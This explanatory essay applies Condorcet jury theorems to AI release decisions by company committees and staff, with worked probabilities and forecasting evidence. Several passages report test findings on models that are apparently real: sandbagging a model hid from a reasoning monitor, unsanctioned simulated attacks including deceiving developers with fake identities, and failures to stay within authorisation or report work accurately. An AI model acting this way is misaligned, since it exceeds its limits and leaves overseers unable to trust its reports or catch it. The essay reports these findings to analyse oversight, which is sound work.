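# Majority votes on AI release and safety decisions: when they pick the better option

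## Who votes on AI release and safety decisions, and what would count as the better option?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems decide, model by model, whether to release a new system, delay it or hold it back. Directors, safety committees and employees sometimes take part in these decisions. People who favour voting on them argue partly that it is fairer and partly that a majority of informed people will be right more often than any one of them alone. The second argument has a mathematical basis in jury theorems, which relate a group's chance of deciding correctly to its size and its members' qualities. The first jury theorem dates back to the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. Whether the theorems apply to AI releases depends on who votes and whether the question has a right answer.

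### Two release decisions in September 2026

OpenAI faced the choice of whether to release a new model twice in September 2026. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October.

The first decision was hard because the evidence on GPT-6 Astra was mixed. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's launch safety report, classes the model as the company's first at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI found it better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within the limits of its tasks, but harder to oversee. OpenAI's automated monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of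 misconduct, and GPT-6 Astra had more control over what it wrote there. When testers told it to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide the fact, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the spoiled answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had already delayed parts of the model's development and release by several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch. The company judged that the safeguards now "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". According to the system card, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and "OpenAI leadership" made that determination. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone voted.

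Less is public about the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons for shelving it in a statement carried by The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Jain said the model had improved in some respects, such as laziness, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its own work to users. Jain did not say which body made the decision or whether its members voted.

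### Who holds the formal power

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, gives three bodies a role in these decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The advisory group can recommend anything from deployment to further testing or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, but the leadership makes the final decision.

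OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the body closest to a jury. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) announced that it would become an independent board committee with four members: Zico Kolter, the chair and a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly general counsel of Sony. The committee still had four members in November 2025. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano announced on 9 September 2026 that he was joining the committee, which makes five members if nobody has left since November 2025. A committee of four can split two against two, and OpenAI's 2024 announcement includes neither a rule for ties nor the number of votes needed for a delay.

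Accounts differ on how much power the committee has. OpenAI gave it, "along with the full board", the authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most*, describes a panel that can halt releases. In the same article, Kolter speaks of the ability to "request delays", which is weaker than ordering them. He also declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore have no track record from which to judge how often the committee was right. They also cannot tell whether it decides by voting or by talking until everyone agrees.

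Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Its members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. The trust's power is mainly over who sits on the board, so it influences particular releases only indirectly. Under the October 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether to deploy a model and informed the board and the trust beforehand. Anthropic had also committed to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It rolled back that commitment in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

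In both companies, executives make ordinary release decisions, and directors can intervene. Staff normally have no binding vote.

People loosely call three different things votes. A binding vote settles the matter, so if a board with the necessary authority votes for a delay, the company delays. An advisory vote produces a recommendation that somebody else may overrule, and the Safety Advisory Group's advice has that status however its members arrive at it. A petition lists only supporters, so an employee who has not signed may disagree, may be afraid to sign, or may never have seen it. Petitions can still influence a company's decisions, as the staff letter did after OpenAI's board voted out its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. A vote's authority is separate from its accuracy, so an advisory majority may be much better evidence about a model than a binding one.

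Companies that want a body with a real vote have to choose its rules. The fullest list of the choices comes from Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*. It is a proposal from 2023 for boards that AI companies might set up, and no developer has adopted it as a whole. They expect virtually all such boards to decide by voting, and the main choices are these:

- **Majority.** A board can require more than half the votes, a larger share such as 67%, or unanimity. It can count the share against all members or only those present. On a board of ten, the first method takes six votes; if seven people attend, the second takes four.
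- **Quorum.** This is the smallest number of members who must take part. Without it, a decision may be void.
- **Voting method.** Members can vote by paper ballot, show of hands, post or electronic means.
- **Abstention.** A member may feel badly informed, or may mildly disapprove without wishing to oppose. Members with a conflict of interest must abstain.

Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring too high a majority or quorum could bias an ethics board towards inaction. A deadlocked board would block an AI release that needs its approval, but allow one that goes ahead unless the board objects. They add that a company could keep the right to override the board, for instance if the company's own directors reach the same majority. When they wrote, the only ethics board with binding power was Meta's Oversight Board, and its power covered decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram.

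### Two ways of being wrong

A body that decides on a release can make a wrong release, putting out a system that the company should have held, or a wrong delay, holding back one that it should have released. With GPT-6 Astra, the fear was that after a wrong release, attackers, or the model acting without authorisation, would break into critical systems. A wrong delay would have kept a powerful tool from the people who repair those systems. OpenAI's tests give a partial measure of that loss. On a set of tasks in which security staff build a trial attack to confirm that a flaw is real, the model completed 2.4% under its standard restrictions and 92% with the permissions that OpenAI grants to vetted defenders.

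Real decisions are seldom a simple choice between releasing a model and holding it back. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced cybersecurity functions. The simplest jury theorems deal with two options, so anyone using them has to reduce the decision to two, such as releasing the model under specific conditions or waiting.

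A wrong delay is also harder to notice than a wrong release. A wrong release may cause an incident, but a wrong delay leaves almost no evidence because nobody sees what people would have done with the model. If OpenAI was mistaken about GPT-6.1 Astra, the public will probably never find out. Even a smooth release is weak evidence that releasing was right, since a system with a 10% chance of causing a disaster will cause none 90% of the time.

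Later evidence on GPT-6 Astra shows how hard the scoring can be. Before the launch, OpenAI tested whether the model would attack surrounding infrastructure when it faced very difficult tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of these tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites the finding as a reason to worry about models already on the market. The finding counts against the release but doesn't settle the matter, because the attacks took place in a simulation and the model often seemed aware of that.

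### Does a right answer exist?

For jury theorems, the better option is the one that would have the better consequences given the facts, whatever the voters think. If a release were right simply because a majority favoured it, the majority could never be wrong, and it would make no sense to ask how reliable majorities are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore requires a fact that makes one option correct and that does not depend on who belongs to the group, how they deliberate or how they count their votes.

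Part of every release question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on what the voters think, such as whether GPT-6 Astra can break into hardened software by itself. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model needed 29 hours to build a working attack on a version of a web browser that lacked some protections, and 12 more hours to adapt it to the official version. It is much harder to establish how likely criminals are to get past the safeguards and how much damage they would do, but voters can still be right or wrong about both.

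How much risk to accept is a different kind of question. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain making this point about the withheld model: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". Two committee members might agree that a model has a 2% chance of enabling a serious cyberattack in its first year, but one would accept up to 5% for the sake of the benefits and the other no more than 1%. They would vote on opposite sides, and further testing could not resolve their disagreement, because it is about how much risk the benefits justify, which no test can measure.

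Critics of jury theorems doubt that there are any facts about what people ought to value. If there are none, a vote that depends on values has no correct result. A majority for release would then show what most members were willing to risk, but it wouldn't be evidence that they were right. This objection seems to me hard to answer when a committee votes only on "Should we release?", because each vote then depends on both how dangerous the member thinks release is and how much danger they will tolerate.

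(Correction: the last sentence above should begin "The objection has no easy answer where a committee votes on the bare question".)

One reply is to split the question, so that the committee votes only on whether the chance of a stated harm exceeds a certain figure, and somebody else sets that figure. Who should set it is open to dispute. Jackson argues that governments should decide whether models are safe enough to release, because companies have strong financial reasons to launch them. Whether or not Jackson is right, the people best able to estimate a risk may not be the people entitled to decide how much of it the public should bear.

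The other reply is to fix the standard before the decision. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even someone who believes that societies construct their moral standards can use a jury theorem, provided the standards were constructed before the vote. OpenAI's framework partly does this. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. A voter can be right or wrong about whether a model meets this definition, although "many" is imprecise. Safeguards must then "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but that phrase sets no numerical threshold, so voters have to rely on their own tolerance for risk.

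A standard also has to stay fixed, but a company can rewrite its own, as Anthropic did when it retreated from its pause commitment. The standard may also be too lax, in which case a committee can apply it correctly and still release a system that it should have held. The replies therefore support the idea of a right answer only for the factual part of a release decision. Judging whether a majority was right about the rest requires first stating how to weigh the consequences.

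### Competence and independence

Where a right answer exists, how good a majority vote is as evidence depends mainly on two properties of the voters. The first is competence, meaning how often a voter picks the better option in a stated class of cases. Competence in this sense is distinct from expertise and seniority. A random guess between two options is right half the time, so a distinguished scientist who is right less often than that on release decisions is incompetent at them.

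The class of cases matters because the same person can be reliable in one class and unreliable in another. A judge may be right about most defendants but wrong about most of those whose accusers lie convincingly. A safety committee could have the same problem with models that conceal their abilities. OpenAI concluded from its tests that if GPT-6 Astra tried to underperform covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Testers had told the model to hide its abilities, so the tests are not evidence that it does so unprompted. But a committee with a good record on ordinary launches could be wrong more often than right about models that do.

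The second property is independence. Two voters are independent if learning whether one of them was right gives no information about whether the other was. A secret ballot doesn't guarantee this. It stops members from copying one another's votes, but it doesn't remove earlier influences they all share, such as the same training or the same test report. At OpenAI, a single internal report on the safeguards informed both the advisory group's recommendation on GPT-6 Astra and the leadership's determination, and company leadership also briefs the board's safety committee on major releases. If a flaw was missing from that report, the advisers and executives probably both missed it, and the directors may well have too, however carefully each of them judged.

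## When is a majority more reliable than its members?

A majority is more reliable than its members if each of them is right more often than wrong and their votes are independent. Condorcet proved this in 1785 for groups whose members are all equally competent. Political scientists took an interest in the result, now called the Condorcet jury theorem, only after Duncan Black rediscovered Condorcet's work in 1958, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

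### Condorcet's theorem

The theorem has three premises: the group chooses between two options, one of which is better; all voters have the same competence, p, which is above one half; and their votes are independent. Under these premises, a larger group is more likely than a smaller one to choose the better option, and its chance of doing so approaches certainty as the group grows. Both conclusions are about groups with an odd number of members, which cannot tie.

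The calculation uses the binomial formula, which also gives the chance of a certain number of heads in a series of coin tosses. In a group of n members, the chance that exactly k of them are right is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n. Adding up the results for every k greater than n/2 gives the chance that the majority is right.

If the five members of a release committee are each independently right 60% of the time, exactly three are right with probability 0.346, exactly four with probability 0.259, and all five with probability 0.078. These add up to 0.683, so a majority vote would be correct about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for any one member. The probability rises to 0.733 with nine members and 0.979 with 101, a figure that List and Goodin (2001) also calculate in *Epistemic Democracy*.

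| Competence of each member | 5 members | 9 members | 101 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.317 | 0.267 | 0.021 |
| 0.51 | 0.519 | 0.525 | 0.580 |
| 0.6 | 0.683 | 0.733 | 0.979 |
| 0.7 | 0.837 | 0.901 | above 0.999 |
| 0.8 | 0.942 | 0.980 | above 0.999 |

The near-certainty that made the theorem famous requires either a large group or very good judges. If members are each right only 51% of the time, a majority vote among even 1,001 of them is right just 73.7% of the time. In a committee of realistic size, the members' competence matters more than their number. Five members who are each right 70% of the time are as reliable, voting by majority, as about two dozen who are each right 60% of the time.

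A committee with an even number of members is no more reliable than one with one fewer member if it settles ties by tossing a coin. At a competence of 0.6, a committee of four would tie 35% of the time and be right with probability 0.648, the same as a committee of three. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had four members before Christiano joined. If it now has five and they met the theorem's premises at this level of competence, Christiano's vote would raise the probability to 0.683.

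### Why adding voters helps

When members vote independently and each has a competence above 0.5, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. This follows from the law of large numbers. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the share of heads may be far from 60% after five tosses, but it will almost certainly be close to 60% after a thousand. Similarly, if members have a competence of 0.6, the share of correct votes settles near 60% as their number grows. The typical deviation from 60% (the standard deviation) is about 22 percentage points with five members and about 5 points with 101. A correct majority needs more than 50% of the votes, which is only 10 points below the expected share, so chance often prevents one in a committee of five but seldom does in a group of 101.

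That explains the limit but not why each increase in size helps. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof that adds two voters at a time to keep the total odd. The two newcomers can change the outcome only if the existing majority leads by one vote and both newcomers vote with the minority.

In the committee of five with a competence of 0.6, the better option leads 3–2 with probability 0.346. Both newcomers are wrong with probability 0.16, so they overturn a correct decision with probability 0.055. The worse option leads 3–2 with probability 0.230, and both newcomers are right with probability 0.36, so they reverse a wrong decision with probability 0.083. The difference of 0.028 raises the committee's reliability from 0.683 to 0.710.

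For any odd group of n = 2m + 1 members, the gain from adding two more is

C(n, m) × (p(1 − p))ᵐ⁺¹ × (2p − 1)

Only the last factor can be negative, and it is positive whenever p is above one half. The gains shrink as the group grows because one-vote margins are less common in larger groups.

Shteingart and colleagues also prove that if the voters are equally competent and neither option is initially more likely to be the better one, no other way of turning such votes into a decision is wrong less often than majority rule. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) presents this argument alongside a fairness argument that Kenneth May published in 1952. May proved that, with two options and an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only rule that always produces a single winner, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and never makes an option lose because it gained support.

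Condorcet's theorem counts a wrong release and a wrong delay as one error each, but a committee that thinks one of them is far worse has reason to require more than a simple majority for the option that risks it.

### Groups whose members are usually wrong

If members are right only 40% of the time, a majority is less reliable than a single member, and larger groups do worse. A committee of five is right with probability 0.317, a committee of nine with probability 0.267, and a group of 101 with probability 0.021. As the group grows, the share of correct votes settles near 40%, so the majority is almost certain to be wrong if the group is large enough. List and Goodin write that the theorem works "equally dramatically in reverse". If most of a company's staff were misjudging this kind of model, asking all of them about a release would make a wrong decision more likely.

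The theorem can't be used to find out whether a group's members are more likely to be right than wrong. Its proof assumes competence and independence, so citing it to support a particular committee's vote takes for granted that the committee has both, which is what most needs to be shown.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2020), in *The Routledge Handbook of Social Epistemology*, offer one reason to doubt that people's chance of being right stays below one half for long. Someone who learned that they were usually wrong could become usually right by reversing every judgment. But members of a release committee can seldom learn that they are usually wrong, because hardly anyone finds out that a delay was a mistake.

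An average above one half is not enough either, because competence can vary from case to case. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) works through an example with 14 advisers, and the mathematics is the same for human voters. If each adviser is right 70% of the time on every question, the majority is right 94% of the time. If each is instead right 89% of the time on half the questions and 51% of the time on the other half, the average is still 70%, but the majority is right only 76% of the time. It is almost always right on the easier half but does little better than chance on the harder half. A safety committee that judges routine launches well but unfamiliar models barely better than chance would have the same weakness, and its average accuracy across all decisions would not reveal it.

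Near-certainty is also unrealistic, because it requires adding voters who are each independent of all the others, and the employees of one company share much of their evidence and training. Dietrich and Spiekermann consider the near-certainty conclusion untenable for almost all real decisions and defend only the claim that larger groups do better. Even that claim can fail if the added members are much less competent than the existing ones.

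### What an observer can learn from the result

The figures so far describe a committee before it votes. Somebody who has seen the result knows more and needs a different calculation.

If voters are independent and equally competent, each vote for an option multiplies the odds that it is the better one by p/(1 − p), and each vote against it divides the odds by the same amount. One vote for and one vote against therefore cancel out. After an 8–6 vote, six pairs cancel and two votes are left over. If the two options were equally likely to be better beforehand, the majority is right with probability

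1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ)

where d is the margin, meaning the votes for the winning option minus the votes for the other. At a competence of 0.7, a margin of two gives 0.845. The size of the group makes no difference, so a 51–49 vote also gives 0.845.

Sasahara and colleagues calculate that, before the same 14 members vote, their majority has a 0.938 chance of being right if the members settle ties by lot. This is higher than the chance after an 8–6 vote because it averages over all the results the group might produce. Many of those results are lopsided and almost certainly correct, while 8–6 is the narrowest majority possible with 14 voters.

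In small committees the drop can be severe. With a margin of one, the formula reduces to p, so a 3–2 vote is as reliable as the opinion of a single member. If five members each have a competence of 0.6, the probability that the majority is right is 0.6 after a 3–2 vote, 0.771 after a 4–1 vote and 0.884 after a unanimous one. Such a committee would split 3–2 in 58% of cases, so an outsider who saw the vote count would usually have no more reason to trust the committee than to trust one member picked at random.

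A divided vote does not mean that anything has gone wrong. Sasahara and colleagues consider 20 voters who are each right 90% of the time. Their majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two of them dissent about 61% of the time. A split also doesn't show whether the members are competent. Five members who are each right 40% of the time would divide 3–2 in 58% of cases, as often as five who are each right 60% of the time, but the majority in those splits would be wrong more often than right.

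*On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List 2004) illustrates the margin formula with two juries whose members are all equally competent. One votes 12–0 to convict and the other 507–493. The second verdict is stronger evidence of guilt, because its margin is 14 and the first jury's is 12.

The result is correct, but it holds only for an observer who already knows how competent the jurors are. If a thousand independent jurors were each right 70% of the time, about 700 of them would agree and a 507–493 vote would be all but impossible, so the vote is itself evidence about competence. Robert Goodin and David Estlund argued in 2004 that a 60–40 vote in a large electorate implies an average voter competence of about 0.6 or about 0.4, without showing which. By the same reasoning, a 507–493 vote suggests a competence of about 0.507 or 0.493. At 0.507, a margin of 14 gives the majority only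 a 60% chance of being right, and at 0.493 the majority is probably wrong. An observer who knew nothing else about the jurors would have good reason to prefer the verdict of the unanimous twelve.

The formula also leaves out how likely each option was to be the better one before anyone voted. List's more general version starts from those odds. Suppose that only one model in ten should be held back, and that 14 members with a competence of 0.7 vote 8–6 to hold the latest one. The odds that it should be held back rise from 1:9 to about 5.4:9, a probability of only 38%, so the majority is still probably wrong. A 9–5 vote would raise the probability to 77%. This assumes that members vote on what they see in this model and have not already allowed for how few models should be held back.

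Finally, opposing votes cancel out only if members are as good at recognising models that are fit for release as those that are unfit. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem* notes that Condorcet assumed this. Members might instead recognise 90% of fit models but only 60% of unfit ones. They would then vote to hold only 10% of fit models but to release 40% of unfit ones, so a vote to hold would be much stronger evidence than a vote to release. If a model was equally likely to be fit or unfit before the vote, and a committee of three voted two to one for release, there would still be a 54% chance that holding was the better option.

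Majority voting would still become more reliable as such a group grew, since both figures are above one half. But the margin alone would no longer be enough to judge how far to trust a given result. List shows that the strength of the evidence from the same margin can then vary with the size of the group.

### Release, restrict or hold

Many release decisions have a middle option, such as the limits OpenAI initially put on GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity functions. A committee facing that decision might have had three options: release the model in full, restrict it or hold it back.

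List and Goodin extended Condorcet's theorem to any number of options under plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins even if it gets less than half. Voters do not have to be right more than half the time, as long as each is more likely to vote for the best option than for any other single option. Suppose each member chooses the best of three options with probability 0.4 and the others with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. The best option is then the most likely to win, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as the group grows, because the law of large numbers implies that the vote shares settle near 40%, 35% and 25%.

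A committee would get little of this benefit. List and Goodin calculate that, with those probabilities, the best option wins outright with probability 0.410 among 11 voters, hardly better than one member's 0.4. The probability rises to 0.605 with 51 voters and 0.965 with 1,001.

Ties are part of the problem, because List and Goodin count a tie as a failure. Suppose each of five members chose the best option with probability 0.5 and the other two with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. More than a quarter of the committee's decisions would end in a tie for first place. The best option would win outright exactly half the time, so the committee would do no better than one member unless it had a good way to break ties. List and Goodin's proof also covers only what happens as the number of members approaches infinity. Dietrich and Spiekermann consider it a plausible conjecture that reliability rises as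 members are added.

The new premise can fail even if most members see the danger. Suppose a model should be held, and each member votes to hold it with probability 0.35, to restrict it with probability 0.25 and to release it in full with probability 0.40. Members reject full release 60% of the time, but those votes are split between holding and restricting, so full release is almost certain to win in a large enough group.

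Other voting rules reduce this problem by using more information. In pairwise comparison, which Condorcet favoured, members rank the options, and the winner is the option that beats each of the others in a two-way majority vote. If everyone who favoured full release or holding in the last example ranked restriction second, restriction would beat full release by about 60% to 40% and holding by about 65% to 35%. The group would still miss the better option, but it would avoid full release. Pairwise comparison can also fail to produce a winner, because one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. This is known as the Condorcet paradox.

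List and Goodin compared five voting rules and found the differences small enough that a group could choose among them on grounds of fairness. This holds for most of their examples, but in some the gap is larger. When each of 51 voters has a 0.4 probability of choosing the best option and a 0.3 probability of choosing each of the other two, the best option wins with probability 0.666 under plurality voting, 0.740 under pairwise comparison, and 0.775 under the Coombs system, which repeatedly removes the option that most voters rank last. These figures depend partly on List and Goodin's assumption about how voters rank their second and third choices, so a different assumption could change the order of the rules.

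A committee can also vote twice, first on whether to release the model at all and then, if it agrees to, on whether to restrict it. Each vote has two options, so Condorcet's original theorem applies to both. But the committee's chance of choosing correctly now depends on which option is right. If nine members have a competence of 0.6 on both questions, the probability that they hold a model that should be held is 0.733, because they need to get only the first vote right. The probability that they restrict a model that should be restricted is only 0.54, assuming success in one vote is independent of success in the other, because they need to get both right.

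## Are staff and directors right more often than wrong about AI safety?

Staff and directors may well be right about most releases, but a vote among them could still let nearly every unsafe system through. Here a system is safe if releasing it is the better option, and unsafe if holding it is. Someone can be very good at recognising safe systems and very poor at recognising unsafe ones, and a single figure for competence doesn't show the difference.

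### Why overall accuracy is the wrong test

Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of the systems that come before a committee are safe, though nobody knows the true share. A member who always votes to release is right 95% of the time without reading any test results, but never stops an unsafe system. A majority vote of five such members gives the same results, because they all vote the same way every time.

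Overall competence is an average of two separate competences, weighted by how common each kind of system is:

p = 0.95 × p(safe) + 0.05 × p(unsafe)

Changing a member's competence on unsafe systems from 0 to 1 changes the total by only five percentage points. The table compares four ways of deciding, assuming that members' votes are independent among safe systems and among unsafe ones, except for the member who always votes the same way.

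| Who decides | Safe systems released | Unsafe systems held | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member who always votes to release | 100% | 0% | 95.0% |
| One member who recognises 99% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones | 99% | 30% | 95.6% |
| A majority of five such members | above 99.9% | 16.3% | 95.8% |
| A majority of five members who each recognise 80% of both | 94.2% | 94.2% | 94.2% |

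In the middle rows, going from one member to five makes the decision slightly more accurate overall but roughly halves the chance of stopping an unsafe system. Each member misses most unsafe systems, so a majority misses even more. The committee in the last row stops almost all unsafe systems but has the lowest overall accuracy. Over 1,000 decisions, it would make about 3 wrong releases and 55 wrong delays, while the member who always votes to release would make 50 wrong releases and no wrong delays. Anyone who thinks a wrong release is much worse than a wrong delay would prefer the committee.

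Modern versions of the jury theorem deal with this by defining competence more strictly. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) defines it as a better than even chance of being right in each of the two possible situations, though the two chances can differ. By that standard, somebody who always votes to release is incompetent, and so is the member in the second row.

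### Unlikely dangers are hard to recognise

Even careful judges can have low competence on unsafe systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "problem of incredible truths", a variant of a difficulty that David Estlund raised in 2008. Its example is a panel of climate experts who must judge whether global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. If it will, most of them may well miss it, because their evidence supports many nearby figures equally. If it won't, they will almost always be right to reject the claim. Their overall competence stays above one half only because such a specific claim is seldom true.

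A danger in an AI system can be just as specific. A model might attack the computers around it only when a task is very hard and it does not recognise the task as a test. Most of the evidence a committee sees would then also fit a harmless explanation.

Even a good test may not change a careful member's vote. Suppose 50 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, and a test flags 80% of the unsafe ones and 10% of the safe ones. It flags 40 unsafe systems and 95 safe ones, so a flagged system has about a 30% chance of being unsafe. A member who reads this evidence correctly and votes for whichever option is more likely to be right will vote to release the system, as would a member who never reads the evidence. For a flagged system to be more likely unsafe than safe, flags would have to be more than 19 times as common among unsafe systems as among safe ones. With this test, they are only eight times as common.

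The wording of the question matters for the same reason. If the committee votes on whether the chance of danger exceeds 10%, the same member will say yes about every flagged system. Wording can also make the claim of safety the unlikely one. "Will this model help amateurs grow a dangerous virus?" covers only one of many dangers, but the answer to "Will nothing go seriously wrong in the first year?" is yes only if every safeguard holds.

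### The forecasting record on AI

No published study appears to have measured how often an AI company's staff or directors make the right release decisions. The closest evidence is the record of people who forecast AI progress. Their record is relevant to majority voting because a median forecast works much like a majority vote. If the median forecaster expects a score of 14%, at least half the group would answer no to "Will the score exceed 20%?"

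Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

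Forecasts about mathematics missed by much more than forecasts about revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, was about 2054. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027 at 7%. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one in September 2026. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now. Todd chose which forecasts to score, including some of Todd's own, so the ranking of the groups is informal.

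The Forecasting Research Institute has more systematic results from its 2022 tournament, which asked 169 superforecasters and specialists 172 questions about threats to humanity. Of those questions, 38 now have answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Across three tests of AI ability and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025, and specialists 8.6%.

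The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), surveys experts more like the voters in question, including technical staff at leading AI companies. These experts have also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

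The experts' forecasts had improved by spring 2026, but not enough. Between 20 April and 11 May, the panel forecast the length of software task, measured in human working time, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median of 3.4 hours for the experts and 3.5 for the superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluator METR put Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The institute's summaries give one figure for all experts, so it's unclear from them whether the companies' own staff did better than the rest.

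Forecasters who expected rapid progress were not always accurate either. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted very fast advances. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that figure to about 75%, using data up to July 2026.

### From forecasting to release decisions

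Skill at predicting what AI will be able to do is only part of judging whether a release is safe. A committee can see how a finished model scored on tests, but it still has to judge what people will do with the model, how well the safeguards will hold, and whether the tests measure the right thing. Two studies of biological risk show how different these judgments can be.

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments. Most thought it would happen after 2030. The paper reported that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

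The second study measured help to real people, and its forecasters made the opposite mistake. A trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks, some with only the internet and some with AI models as well. Some of the models ran without their biosecurity safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the outcome. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete all three tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without AI, a difference small enough to be chance. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is evidence about the forecasters' judgment more than about what current models can do.

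A committee that underestimates a model's abilities is likely to release unsafe systems, and one that overestimates how much those abilities help an attacker is likely to delay safe ones. Forecasters have made both mistakes within the same field, so their record doesn't establish whether staff and directors are right more than half the time about either kind of system.

We also can't use people's accuracy on short-range questions to tell whose view of the larger risks to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their views of the larger risks. In the laboratory study, the middle half of the estimated probabilities of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Those who forecast the trial most accurately gave estimates only slightly different from the rest.

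Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that then didn't happen. Like a member who always votes to release, such a rule scores well until an unlikely event happens.

### Safety researchers, other staff and outside directors

Safety researchers know the tests best, but they may not be the best judges of unsafe systems, because knowing a subject doesn't guarantee skill at predicting what other people will do with it. In the laboratory study, virologists made the worst forecasts, with a median of 40% for the novices with AI, against 16% for superforecasters. There were only 17 virologists, and Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between groups are noisy. Still, a safety researcher could similarly understand a model well but misjudge the criminals who might use it.

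Other employees may know things that the safety team doesn't, such as how customers use a product or how often a safeguard breaks down. Most will have spent less time on the test results than the safety team, and some stand to gain financially from a launch. In a vote of all staff, each employee has little reason to catch up on the reading, because one vote among thousands rarely decides the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that members of large, anonymous bodies may feel less responsible and put in less effort, so group size can itself lower competence.

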